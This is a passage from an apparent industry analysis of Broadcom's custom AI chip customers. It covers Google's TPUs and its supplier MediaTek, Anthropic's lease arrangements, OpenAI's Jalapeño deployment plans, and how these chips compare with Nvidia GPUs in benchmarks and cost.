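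Google and MediaTek haven't clarified this. Gupta and Mugazambi name no outside design partner, and MediaTek told investors only that it was working for "a US hyperscale customer". Tan is the best available source because he is unlikely to be wrong about which chip his own company ships. Kuo also describes the 8i family as Broadcom's.

The word "design" overstates what either supplier does. According to Counterpoint, Google itself designs the v8t's computing die, and MediaTek supplies the input/output die, which moves data on and off the chip. Google has instead bought a "turnkey" product from Broadcom, meaning a finished package that includes the memory.

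MediaTek's own schedule supports Tan's claim about timing. In the spring, MediaTek expected about $2 billion of revenue from AI accelerators in the fourth quarter of 2026. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that MediaTek's first custom AI accelerator would enter production that quarter, at least two months after Broadcom began shipping the v8i. At the end of October, Liu (2026) reported in *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%* that shipments were accelerating.

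MediaTek was still on the schedule it had given investors. Only Tan has said that the v8t started first. His claim would be hard to believe if MediaTek joined the program in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* says. But a chip like this usually takes more than a year to develop, so MediaTek had probably been working on it for some time by then.

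### The long-term agreement with Google

Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors dated April 6, describes two agreements with Google. Under the first, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of Google's TPUs. Under the second, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031".

Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) gave 2031 as the end date for both the chips and the components. In Broadcom's sentence, the date comes at the end of the clause about networking and may apply only to networking. The words "up to" also make 2031 the latest year the supply could end, which is weaker than a promise to buy until then.

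Broadcom disclosed no prices or minimum quantities. The agreement evidently doesn't make Broadcom the only supplier, since MediaTek was already preparing the v8t for production and designing a second accelerator. The "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year that Tan mentioned in September are planned under the agreement, but Google may not have committed to buying that much.

### How Anthropic gets Google's chips

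Google designs the TPU, but Broadcom counts Anthropic as a separate XPU customer because Anthropic also gets TPUs through Broadcom without Google buying them first.

Anthropic can get TPUs in two ways. One is to rent them from Google's cloud, in which case Google buys the chips from Broadcom and runs them in its own data centers. Broadcom still earns revenue from these chips, but from Google rather than Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, in its amended filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for capacity whether or not it uses it. The money falls due only as Google delivers the capacity.

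Anthropic's other way to get TPU capacity is through Broadcom. In the April filing, Broadcom said that from 2027 Anthropic would "access through Broadcom" about 3.5 gigawatts of it. Tan's later figure for 2027 is 5 gigawatts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the quarterly fees with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. Outside investors financed the first gigawatt through the AI XPV platform.

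| | Through Google's cloud | Through Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the chip | Google, with Broadcom or MediaTek | Google, with Broadcom |
| Who orders it from the supplier | Google | Anthropic, or a company financed on its behalf |
| Who owns it | Google | Broadcom or outside investors, while Anthropic leases it |
| Who hosts it | Google | Outside operators, and later perhaps Anthropic |
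| What Anthropic pays | Cloud fees to Google | Lease fees |
| What Google receives | At least $121.3 billion | No disclosed fee |

Who owns and hosts the chips that come through Broadcom can vary by deployment. In April, Broadcom said the parties were still talking to "operational and financial partners". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers.

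It isn't clear what Google earns when Anthropic gets TPUs through Broadcom. Google presumably wants something for letting another company use its design, but Broadcom's April filing mentions no license fee. Alphabet, Google's parent, began recording revenue from sales of TPU systems in the quarter to June 30, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026). If some of those systems go to Anthropic, Google may be earning a margin on the hardware as well as cloud rental fees.

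Google also gains as an investor. According to Rijo, it can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Zinner (2026) found in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders or lenders. Google therefore has reasons to help Anthropic get TPUs even when its own cloud doesn't host them.

Under the published terms, Anthropic owes Google its minimum payment even if business is poor, but Broadcom told investors that Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". Some of the leases may be stricter than that sentence suggests, but it is a clear warning that not all the capacity in Tan's forecast is guaranteed.

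### Will Anthropic overtake Google?

Tan said Anthropic was "on track to become our largest XPU customer in 2027" and to remain so in 2028. He did not say that Anthropic had already passed Google. His ranking covers only XPUs, so it excludes Google's purchases of networking chips.

Anthropic may already be close to Google in XPU spending. If XPUs bring in about 70% of the $58 billion of AI revenue expected for fiscal 2026, they account for roughly $40 billion. If Broadcom were to deliver all $21 billion of Anthropic's earlier orders within that year, Anthropic would make up about half of XPU revenue and would almost certainly be ahead of Google, but Tan's wording suggests that some of the chips will arrive after the fiscal year's end on November 1.

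His ranking also puts an upper limit on Google's "multi-tens of billions" a year. If XPUs keep their 73% share of AI revenue, they will bring in about $84 billion in fiscal 2027. If Anthropic is the larger buyer, Google accounts for less than half of that, or at most about $42 billion.

In 2028, Tan expects OpenAI to be the second-largest XPU customer, which puts Google third at best. The third-largest customer can account for at most a third of the $168 billion that XPUs would bring in, or about $56 billion. Google's purchases could still grow a lot within that limit, as Tan expects. This assumes that he ranked customers by revenue and that the calendar years he named roughly match Broadcom's fiscal years.

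The ranking is based on who buys the chips, so a TPU that Google buys and rents to Anthropic counts toward Google's total. Anthropic probably uses a larger share of the chips than it buys. If Anthropic moved some of its planned capacity from Broadcom's leases to Google's cloud, Google could become the largest customer again even if Broadcom sold the same number of chips.

### Why Google isn't buying more

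On the September call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Tan why Google wasn't taking more chips when it keeps saying it is short of supply. Tan talked about how Broadcom helps the two AI labs and about their plans to run their own data centers, but did not return to the question about Google.

The best-documented reason is Google's other supplier, MediaTek. Counterpoint expects shipments of the v8t and its successor to grow from about 400,000 in 2026 to almost 5 million in 2028, and attributes the change to how the memory is bought. When Broadcom supplies the whole package, it buys the high-bandwidth memory and adds 15–20% to the price, according to Counterpoint. With MediaTek, Google buys the memory itself.

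In the earlier example of a $10,000 accelerator with $3,000 of added memory, avoiding the markup would save only $450 to $600 per chip, or 3% to 4% of the full price. Over millions of chips, that comes to billions of dollars. The markup also does little to raise Broadcom's margin, because a product resold for 15–20% more than it cost has a gross margin of only 13% to 17%.

Google could also be short of buildings and power rather than chips, in which case more TPUs wouldn't help. Tan's remarks about data center sites apply to Google as much as to the labs. Or Google may want more chips than Broadcom can get made, since Tan said demand exceeds the $115 billion forecast for fiscal 2027. In that case, some of Anthropic's growth would come from chips that Google wanted. Kuo's report of a cut in Google's 2027 orders is hard to reconcile with a chip shortage, unless a shortage of another component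 forced the cut.

Anthropic's leases may also account for some of the difference, because Google doesn't have to buy and host the TPUs that Anthropic gets through Broadcom. Google Cloud also offers its customers Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, so Google doesn't rely on TPUs alone.

### Google's other suppliers

MediaTek's AI business is still small next to Broadcom's. It expected $2 billion in AI revenue for the fourth quarter of 2026, about a sixth of Broadcom's XPU revenue in the three months to early August. Revenue exaggerates the gap, though, because Broadcom's sales include memory, which Google buys separately for MediaTek's chips. Counterpoint expects MediaTek to have 26% of the market for custom AI server chips by units in 2028, second to Broadcom.

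Since the spring, MediaTek has raised its 2027 target from 10–15% of the custom chip market to 15–20%, according to Liu (2026) in *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges*. TrendForce reports that MediaTek estimates the market at $70 billion to $80 billion, which already looks too low because Broadcom's XPUs alone could bring in $84 billion in fiscal 2027. MediaTek's higher target doesn't necessarily mean lower sales for Broadcom.

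MediaTek's second accelerator is taking longer than planned. In the spring, the company was aiming for mass production by the end of 2027. *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that by November it was telling investors the project was on track for the first quarter of 2028. EconoTimes, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, attributed a delay to design revisions. Counterpoint had warned in April about the packaging, for which MediaTek proposed a newer Intel method called EMIB-T. If the chip is delayed again, Google will have to get more of its TPUs from Broadcom in fiscal 2028 or do without them.

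Tan argues that Broadcom can keep Google as a customer because it has the best circuits for moving data between chips, long experience with memory and packaging, and a record of getting TPUs right the first time. He called these "very deep moats". MediaTek's work on the v8t directly tests that claim, because the input/output die it supplies does the data-moving work in which Broadcom says it leads. If the v8t performs well in large numbers, Google will have much less reason to pay Broadcom extra.

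Google may divide the work on later TPU generations among more chip designers. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* reported that MediaTek had won the exclusive order for a version of the ninth-generation TPU that handles both training and inference. If that is right, MediaTek will compete with Broadcom's inference chips too. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google is adding more design partners for the tenth generation. Counterpoint also expects Marvell, another American chip designer, to do more custom work for Google.

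### Relying on six customers

Tan told analysts that he was "so glad we have only six customers to deal with", because Broadcom has to match each customer's chips with memory, substrates and finished buildings, which it can do closely for six companies but not for six hundred.

The disadvantage is that a change in one customer's plans can change the whole forecast. Anthropic accounts for half of the planned capacity in both 2027 and 2028. If its share of XPU revenue is similar, it will buy about $84 billion of chips in fiscal 2028. If it bought a quarter less, Broadcom would lose $21 billion, or 9% of the year's AI revenue, before counting the networking chips sold with the accelerators.

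TPUs carry less of this risk than most custom chips because they have more than one possible user. If Anthropic wanted fewer, Google could put the rest into its own data centers and rent them to someone else. OpenAI's and Meta's chips have no second buyer. But Google would need spare buildings and power for the extra TPUs, and it could bargain hard over the price.

Because Google and Anthropic both buy the v8i, a serious flaw in the design would delay deliveries to both at once. Anthropic uses TPUs that Google designs, so Google's choice of supplier partly determines where Anthropic's orders go. If Google chose MediaTek for a future inference chip, Broadcom could lose both companies' business for that generation.

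Such a switch is unlikely to lower the fiscal 2027 forecast much, since Broadcom is already shipping the v8i. The fiscal 2028 forecast is less certain. Tan named no chip for the 10 gigawatts he expects to deliver to Anthropic that year, and MediaTek's second accelerator is due to enter mass production midway through Broadcom's first two quarters.

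## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and the 5 gigawatts planned for 2028

OpenAI buys fewer Broadcom chips than Google or Anthropic today, but Tan expects its deployments to grow faster than Anthropic's. In September, he forecast 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027 and "over 5 gigawatts" of Jalapeño and its successor combined in 2028. That would make OpenAI Broadcom's second-largest XPU customer, behind Anthropic. Part of the 2028 figure depends on the successor, whose design wasn't finished when Tan gave the forecast.

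### The 10-gigawatt agreement

OpenAI and Broadcom announced their collaboration on October 13, 2025. OpenAI (2025) said it would design 10 gigawatts of accelerators and the systems around them, and that Broadcom would help develop and deploy them. Broadcom would start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The racks would use Broadcom's Ethernet chips throughout, so Broadcom would also earn networking revenue from each one.

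The 10-gigawatt plan was less firm than the headline suggested. The companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but they had signed only a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet outlines a deal before the full contract and usually doesn't bind either side.

The companies disagree slightly about their roles in designing the chip. According to Axios, OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge, while Tan says the two "co-develop" the chip. The division of work matters if OpenAI wants another supplier. It could in principle take its architecture elsewhere, but the new supplier would have to redo the physical design and replace any circuits that belong to Broadcom.

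Broadcom's role in the racks may also have shrunk. In the 2025 announcement, Broadcom was to deploy them, but in June 2026 OpenAI credited Celestica with the board, rack and system work. If Celestica sells the finished racks, Broadcom will collect less per gigawatt than the 2025 announcement implied.

### How long the chip took

Tan says Jalapeño took about a year to develop. OpenAI says it took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. A summary line in OpenAI's June announcement reads "from design to production in nine months", but the text below it specifies that the nine months end at tape-out.

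Other counts are longer because they start earlier. SemiAnalysis' *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024 and counts about 16 months from the team's first hire to tape-out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had been working with Broadcom for 18 months, which puts the start at about April 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

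If the 16 months began in mid-2024, tape-out came around October 2025, about when the companies announced their agreement. OpenAI's nine months would then have started in early 2025. Broadcom shipped the first chips between May and July 2026, so the whole project took about two years, which is still fast for a company's first chip.

OpenAI attributes some of the speed of the chip's development to its own models. In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), it says AI helped engineers explore different implementations, shortened the cycle of testing and revision, and improved the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fit on the chip. OpenAI doesn't say how many months this saved.

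### From first shipments to large-scale use

The first shipments were probably small. On August 25, more than three weeks after the quarter ended, OpenAI was still running production qualification tests, which show whether a chip and its system are ready for volume production. On the September call, Tan spoke of "production shipments" of Google's v8i and Meta's MTIA, but said only that Broadcom had "shipped" Jalapeño and would keep shipping it from August to October.

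OpenAI plans to start using the chip in its computing infrastructure by the end of 2026. It expects to have only a limited number of systems in place this year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). That would technically meet the original start date, but in June Tan had suggested a larger deployment, with "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026".

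| | Announced in October 2025 | Latest plan |
|---|---|---|
| First systems | Second half of 2026 | By the end of 2026, in limited numbers |
| Added in 2027 | – | 1.3 GW |
| Added in 2028 | – | Over 5 GW |
| All 10 GW in place | End of 2029 | – |

Tan called the 1.3 gigawatts for 2027, 13% of the original 10 gigawatts, a "planned deployment" and said it was on track. He described the 5 gigawatts for 2028, about four-fifths of the capacity planned for the two years, only as "line of sight".

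The 2025 agreement adds little certainty to the 2028 figure. If OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, 3 in 2028 and 5.7 in 2029, it would complete the 10 gigawatts on time but fall 2 gigawatts short of Tan's plan for 2028. At the $11.5 billion per gigawatt that Broadcom's forecasts imply, the shortfall would be worth $23 billion, or 10% of the AI revenue forecast for fiscal 2028. At Tan's price of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, it would be worth at least $40 billion.

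The number of chips is also large for a company that has never run its own hardware at scale. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, so 1.3 gigawatts could power about 1.9 million chips and 5 gigawatts about 7.1 million, before allowing for cooling and networking. In OpenAI's tests, sustained power stayed at or below 550 watts. If that holds in daily use, OpenAI may be able to run more chips on the same electricity supply, which would raise Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt.

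Software could also slow the first deployments. Each new family of models needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip. OpenAI says that within two months its engineers, using its AI coding tools, got good performance from three models that weren't in the original production plan. That is encouraging, but serving ChatGPT's users around the clock is harder than running a benchmark.

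OpenAI says it will continue to "widely deploy" accelerators from Nvidia and other suppliers for training and inference. Jalapeño did well in its first published tests, which the next section examines, but OpenAI could still use other chips at some of its 2028 sites if Broadcom's were late.

### Where the chips will go

In early December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips* reported that OpenAI was discussing a site for about 300 megawatts of the chips. OpenAI would lease the data center from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

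Three hundred megawatts is 23% of the 2027 plan and enough to run about 430,000 chips at their rated power. If the site is meant for 2027, OpenAI was still arranging space for a substantial part of that year's chips a month before the year began. To deploy 5 gigawatts in 2028, it would need almost 17 sites of this size, or about one every three weeks.

The Decoder reported in June that Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of the chips, presumably to run OpenAI's models in its own data centers. That would spread the cost, but OpenAI's schedule would then depend partly on Microsoft's buildings and budget.

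Jalapeño is for OpenAI's own use for now. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*, reported that OpenAI had not ruled out a wider rollout but expected to have its "hands full" for "a good long time". Outside customers would make the chip less risky for Broadcom, since they could use the capacity if OpenAI needed less. The chip can already run other developers' models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, so the obstacle to a wider rollout isn't mainly technical.

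### What can go wrong after tape-out

Until tape-out, engineers can correct a mistake by editing a file. They then wait three to four months for the first wafers before they can test real chips for mistakes their simulations missed.

A logic error may make the chip give wrong answers in rare situations. The chip may also calculate correctly but run too slowly or too hot. Even a sound design can be difficult to manufacture, especially at Jalapeño's size, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Other problems appear only when the manufacturer joins the chip to its memory, or after weeks of testing at high temperature.

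Engineers can work around some faults in software or by switching off a small part of the chip. If the fault is in the wiring, they may need to replace only the masks for the upper layers, and can sometimes use partly finished wafers that the foundry has set aside. The worst case is a full redesign, which requires new masks and another full manufacturing run.

Tan estimates that redesigning a leading-edge chip takes about $30 million and six months. At least half of that time would go to making the new wafers, so adding engineers could shorten it only a little. The six-month delay could matter much more than the $30 million, which is a tiny sum for a company that expects $230 billion of AI revenue in a year.

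Jalapeño seems not to have needed a full redesign. By June, engineering samples were running AI models in the lab at the speed and power planned for production. If tape-out was around October 2025, there would hardly have been time to make the first chips, find a serious fault and make them again.

### The second and third generations

Tan said in September that Jalapeño's successor was "approaching tape-out", so the design may well be at the factory by now. Jalapeño's schedule is a rough guide to when the successor might ship and be deployed. Jalapeño first shipped seven to nine months after its estimated tape-out date, and OpenAI planned to first deploy it about 14 months after that date.

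If the successor reached tape-out in October 2026 and then took as long as Jalapeño, Broadcom would first ship it between May and July 2027. OpenAI would start using it around the end of that year and could deploy it in large numbers in 2028. That fits Tan's plan but leaves little time for delays. A six-month redesign would push first use to the middle of 2028, a few months before Broadcom's fiscal year ends on October 29. OpenAI could move faster the second time, since it will already have software, racks and staff who have run Jalapeño.

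The cost of a delay depends on how OpenAI divides the 5 gigawatts between the two chips, which Tan didn't say. If the successor accounts for half and OpenAI installs it evenly through 2028, a six-month delay would move 1.25 gigawatts into 2029. Broadcom would lose about $14 billion of 2028 revenue at $11.5 billion per gigawatt, or at least $25 billion at Tan's price. Even the smaller amount is more than 450 times the $30 million cost of the redesign.

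OpenAI could fill some of the gap with more Jalapeño chips. But Broadcom would have to order the extra wafers months ahead and find packaging capacity and memory for them. OpenAI might also prefer to save scarce power for a better chip that was only six months away. Broadcom's record of taking Google's TPUs into production without a redesign makes this kind of delay less likely, but Jalapeño's successor is a different design from a much less experienced customer.

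The third generation is unlikely to affect the fiscal 2028 forecast. In August, OpenAI said it was "taking shape", while the second was "deep in development". A chip that followed Jalapeño's timetable would have to reach tape-out by about October 2027 for OpenAI to start using it by the end of 2028. For Broadcom, the third generation is mainly a sign that OpenAI intends to keep working with the company.

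### The partnership with Samsung

A week after Tan's call, OpenAI said it was also working with Samsung. At a press conference in Seoul on September 9, Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, referred to "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". Reuters' *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026) reported that Kim didn't elaborate and that Samsung said it couldn't confirm information about customers.

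Samsung makes memory and also runs a foundry that competes with TSMC, so Kim's remark could refer to several kinds of work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* took it to mean that Samsung's foundry might make some of OpenAI's processors alongside TSMC. OpenAI didn't say whether it meant Jalapeño or a later chip.

If Samsung only manufactures the chips, it would take work from TSMC and not from Broadcom. That could help Broadcom ship more chips, because TSMC's advanced wafers are in short supply. But a design made for one foundry can't be manufactured at another without changes. Engineers have to redo much of the physical design for the new manufacturing process, and Broadcom would need versions of its high-speed circuits that work on that process.

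Samsung is more likely to make the third generation than the second, because a chip approaching tape-out in early September would already have been designed for a particular foundry, and switching at that stage would have delayed it by many months. Samsung could still make the second generation if OpenAI chose it from the start, which Kim's remark doesn't rule out.

Samsung may instead be supplying high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent in 2025 to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. If OpenAI bought the memory for its accelerators directly, Broadcom's revenue per chip would fall, but its profit would fall much less, because Broadcom earns a low margin on memory. Google already buys memory directly for the chips it develops with MediaTek.

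Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*, argued that Broadcom would face a real threat only if OpenAI gave Samsung the design work on a successor to Jalapeño or chose another company's technology to link the accelerators inside its racks. OpenAI had announced neither. Tan's statement that Broadcom is developing both the second and third generations also makes it unlikely that OpenAI will replace Broadcom soon, though Samsung could still do part of the work on either chip.

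## Custom accelerators compared with Nvidia GPUs

On the September call, Hock Tan compared Broadcom's custom chips with Nvidia's GPUs. He said the TPU v8i at least matches Nvidia's Vera Rubin, and that OpenAI's Jalapeño outperforms the older Grace Blackwell at inference. He also said that a chip developed for one lab's own models "will outperform any GPU" at half the cost. OpenAI's published tests support the claim about Grace Blackwell. The other claims are harder to judge, partly because Tan didn't say what he was measuring.

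Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin are successive generations of Nvidia systems, each named after its central processor and its GPU. Grace Blackwell comes in two versions, the GB200 and the later GB300, also called Blackwell Ultra. The NVL72 form of these systems combines 72 GPUs in one rack.

### Six ways to compare chips

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Throughput | Tokens a system processes per second for all its users together |
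| Latency | How long one user waits, either for the full answer or between tokens |
| Performance per watt | Throughput divided by electric power |
| Price per chip | What the buyer pays for one accelerator |
| Cost per gigawatt | What the buyer pays for enough equipment to use a gigawatt |
| Cost per token | All the costs of owning and running the system, divided by the tokens it produces |

A chip that handles many users' requests in one batch reads the model's parameters from memory once for all of them, so it produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer. One chip can therefore perform better when a service is busy, and another when a few users want very fast answers.

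### OpenAI's Jalapeño results

OpenAI published its first results on August 25, a week before Tan's call. It used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that measures the full process of serving a request. Each request had roughly 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and the systems generated one token at a time.

OpenAI ran three open models: its own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 with 670 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with a trillion. It divided throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. In each cell, Jalapeño's result comes before Nvidia's:

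| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | 85,448 / 44,960 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 18,195 / 11,862 |
| Jalapeño's advantage at peak | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Shortest time for a full answer, seconds | 1.03 / 1.80 | 1.65 / 5.99 | 1.56 / 5.31 |
| Shortest time between tokens, milliseconds | 0.69 / 1.87 | 1.43 / 5.90 | 1.44 / 5.48 |
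| Tokens per second per kilowatt at Nvidia's fastest speed per user | 22,935 / 427 | 12,258 / 118 | 6,744 / 120 |

The last row shows Jalapeño with an advantage of 54 to 104 times at the fastest speed per user that Nvidia's hardware can reach. Nvidia's hardware reaches that speed only when it serves very few people at once, which leaves most of its capacity unused, while Jalapeño can still serve many users. The advantage applies to customers who pay extra for very fast answers, but the peak figures are a better guide for a busy service.

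Dividing throughput by power also helps Jalapeño, because it is a smaller chip. Multiplying the peak figures by each chip's rated power gives throughput per chip. On that basis, Jalapeño does about 11% more work than a GB200 on GPT-OSS, but 17% less than a GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and 23% less on Kimi K2.5. OpenAI argues that power is the more useful basis, which makes sense for a company limited more by electricity than by money or floor space.

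SemiAnalysis checked the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that Jalapeño scored about as well as Nvidia's chips on a set of math problems, so it hadn't gained speed by giving worse answers. SemiAnalysis also found that Jalapeño beat Blackwell on performance per watt in almost all scenarios, even when Nvidia's systems used a technique for producing several tokens at once and Jalapeño did not.

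SemiAnalysis also noted that OpenAI supplied the numbers, that it had not run its own full set of tests, and that it had not seen Jalapeño's results on AgentX, a harder benchmark with long, many-step conversations like those of AI agents. Such conversations put more strain on the software that routes requests and stores earlier context, so a chip that does well on single requests may do worse on them.

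### Jalapeño against Vera Rubin

SemiAnalysis called the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, as does Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin was starting to reach customers in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of its own chip. Tan may also have compared Jalapeño with Vera Rubin. In StatementDog's transcript, he calls Jalapeño "comparable to very robust GPUs", which is probably a mishearing of "Vera Rubin GPUs".

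In the best available comparison, SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's Vera Rubin. It compared Jalapeño's results with figures that Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave published for Vera Rubin in July. Only Vera Rubin had the help of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together.

The two produced almost the same number of output tokens per dollar, which doesn't fit Tan's figure of the same work at half the cost. But SemiAnalysis estimates that speculative decoding cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. If it only halved Jalapeño's cost, Tan's figure would be about right.

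The software for both chips was still immature, so the ranking could change. SemiAnalysis saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double at some speeds in under two weeks. It also reported that a revised version of Jalapeño, already at the factory, should do about 25% more work per watt. Nvidia has far more engineers to improve Vera Rubin's software.

Jalapeño's production schedule puts it at a disadvantage against Nvidia's GPUs. SemiAnalysis expects most of its production toward the end of 2027. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia plans to have Vera Rubin Ultra on the market by then and to follow it with its next generation, Feynman, in 2028. Much of OpenAI's first large deployment will therefore compete with a GPU that neither company has included in its published comparisons.

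### The TPU v8i against Vera Rubin

Tan's claim for the v8i is the boldest of the performance claims, but he gave no figures for it in his prepared remarks. Google itself compares the v8i with its previous TPU, Ironwood.

The specifications rule out one reading of the claim. SemiAnalysis gives Rubin's figures per computing die, and each Rubin GPU has two. Its memory bandwidth in the table is an estimate, calculated from the speed SemiAnalysis reports for each connection and eight stacks of memory:

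| | TPU v8i | Jalapeño (revised version) | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 10.1 quadrillion | 13.4 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 8.6 | 15.4 | about 19.7 |
| Rated power, watts | – | 700 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Most chips in one closely linked group | 1,152 | 2,048 | 72 in an NVL72 rack |

One v8i has 29% of a Rubin GPU's arithmetic throughput and about 44% of its memory bandwidth, so it is very unlikely to match Rubin chip for chip. Tan's claim could still hold per watt or per dollar. To equal Rubin's bandwidth per watt, the v8i could draw no more than about 790 to 1,000 watts, depending on Rubin's power setting, which is plausible for a chip of its kind.

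The v8i could also gain from its larger groups of chips and its 384 megabytes of fast on-chip memory. Specifications set only an upper limit on throughput, and actual throughput depends on how much of the hardware's capacity the software can use. Testing both systems on the same model at the same response speed would compare them much better than a list of components.

### Why specialization helps

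A GPU has to serve many kinds of customers. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck, quoted in Andy730's *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, says the company's platform runs pre-training, post-training, inference and scientific simulation. An inference chip can omit some of those capabilities and use the power for other functions. Jalapeño, an inference chip, has about 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per kilowatt of rated power, compared with about 11 for Nvidia's Rubin at its lower power setting. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text.

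Jalapeño also moves data over shorter distances. OpenAI divided the chip into slices, each with quick access to its own part of the memory, and places the model's data close to the circuits that use it. In a GPU, a request for data passes through a more complicated memory system, which adds delay. The GPU can hide this delay by working on many other requests while it waits, but not when there are only a few users. This helps explain why Jalapeño's lead is largest at high speeds per user.

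Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that progress is fastest when models, software and hardware improve together. A lab that knows what its next model will look like can prepare a chip for it before a GPU vendor hears about the model.

The public results don't support Tan's explanation that Jalapeño wins because it suits one lab's models. Two of the three models OpenAI tested came from other companies. SemiAnalysis calls Jalapeño a general inference chip and says press reports that it was tuned to OpenAI's models are wrong. OpenAI says Jalapeño's advantage was larger on OpenAI's own frontier models in internal tests, but it hasn't published those numbers.

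If the gain comes from specializing in inference, Nvidia can specialize too. It is already combining Vera Rubin with inference processors based on technology from the chip company Groq.

The phrase "any GPU" is too strong in any case. SemiAnalysis notes that first-generation custom chips usually aren't competitive, and that Meta's and Microsoft's programs had struggled despite starting much earlier. Jalapeño is good evidence that a capable team can design a chip that beats a GPU, though it is much weaker evidence that the next team will succeed.

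### What specialization costs

Jalapeño isn't meant for training, so OpenAI still needs other chips. Discussing the company's computing needs, its hardware chief, Richard Ho, told Axios, "Nvidia is part of that. AMD is part of that." A GPU can train a model one month and serve it the next, but a lab that uses both kinds of chip has to decide in advance how much capacity it wants of each.

Software is another expense. Nvidia has spent about 20 years building CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, and Buck says more than 10 million developers work on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had to start from nothing, and some of Jalapeño's kernels run to about 3,000 lines.

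AI has made this work much cheaper. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, kernels written by OpenAI's models ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by the company's own experts. SemiAnalysis thinks this could end CUDA's advantage. That seems most likely for labs that can use their own coding models and need to support only a few AI models, and less likely for cloud providers, which have to run whatever software their customers bring.

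Models may also change after a chip's design is fixed, so OpenAI made Jalapeño less specialized than it could have. Some operators use separate pools of chips to process prompts and generate answers, and tune each pool to its task. OpenAI uses the same chips for both because the balance between the two tasks shifts during the day and between kinds of products. It gives up some efficiency so that fewer chips sit idle.

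A custom chip is also harder to resell than a GPU, which matters to lenders as well as to the owner.

### How many chips pay for a design

A custom chip has to save enough money per unit to cover the fixed cost of designing it. For a buyer choosing between the two, the break-even number of chips is

*N* = *F* / (*r* × *G* − *C*)

where *F* is the fixed cost, *G* the price of a GPU, *C* the price of a custom chip and *r* the share of a GPU's work that one custom chip does.

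Suppose the design and its software cost $500 million, a GPU sells for $40,000 and a custom chip for half that. If the custom chip does 80% as much work, roughly Jalapeño's result against the GB300 on the two larger models, it replaces $32,000 worth of GPU. The buyer saves $12,000 on each chip and recovers the fixed cost after about 41,700 of them. The prices are only illustrative, but they show how sensitive the result is:

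| Case | Saving per custom chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $12,000 | 41,700 |
| Design and software cost $2 billion | $12,000 | 167,000 |
| Nvidia cuts its price by 20% | $5,600 | 89,300 |
| A new kind of model lowers the chip to 60% of a GPU's work | $4,000 | 125,000 |
| A new GPU does twice the work at the same price | −$4,000 | Never |

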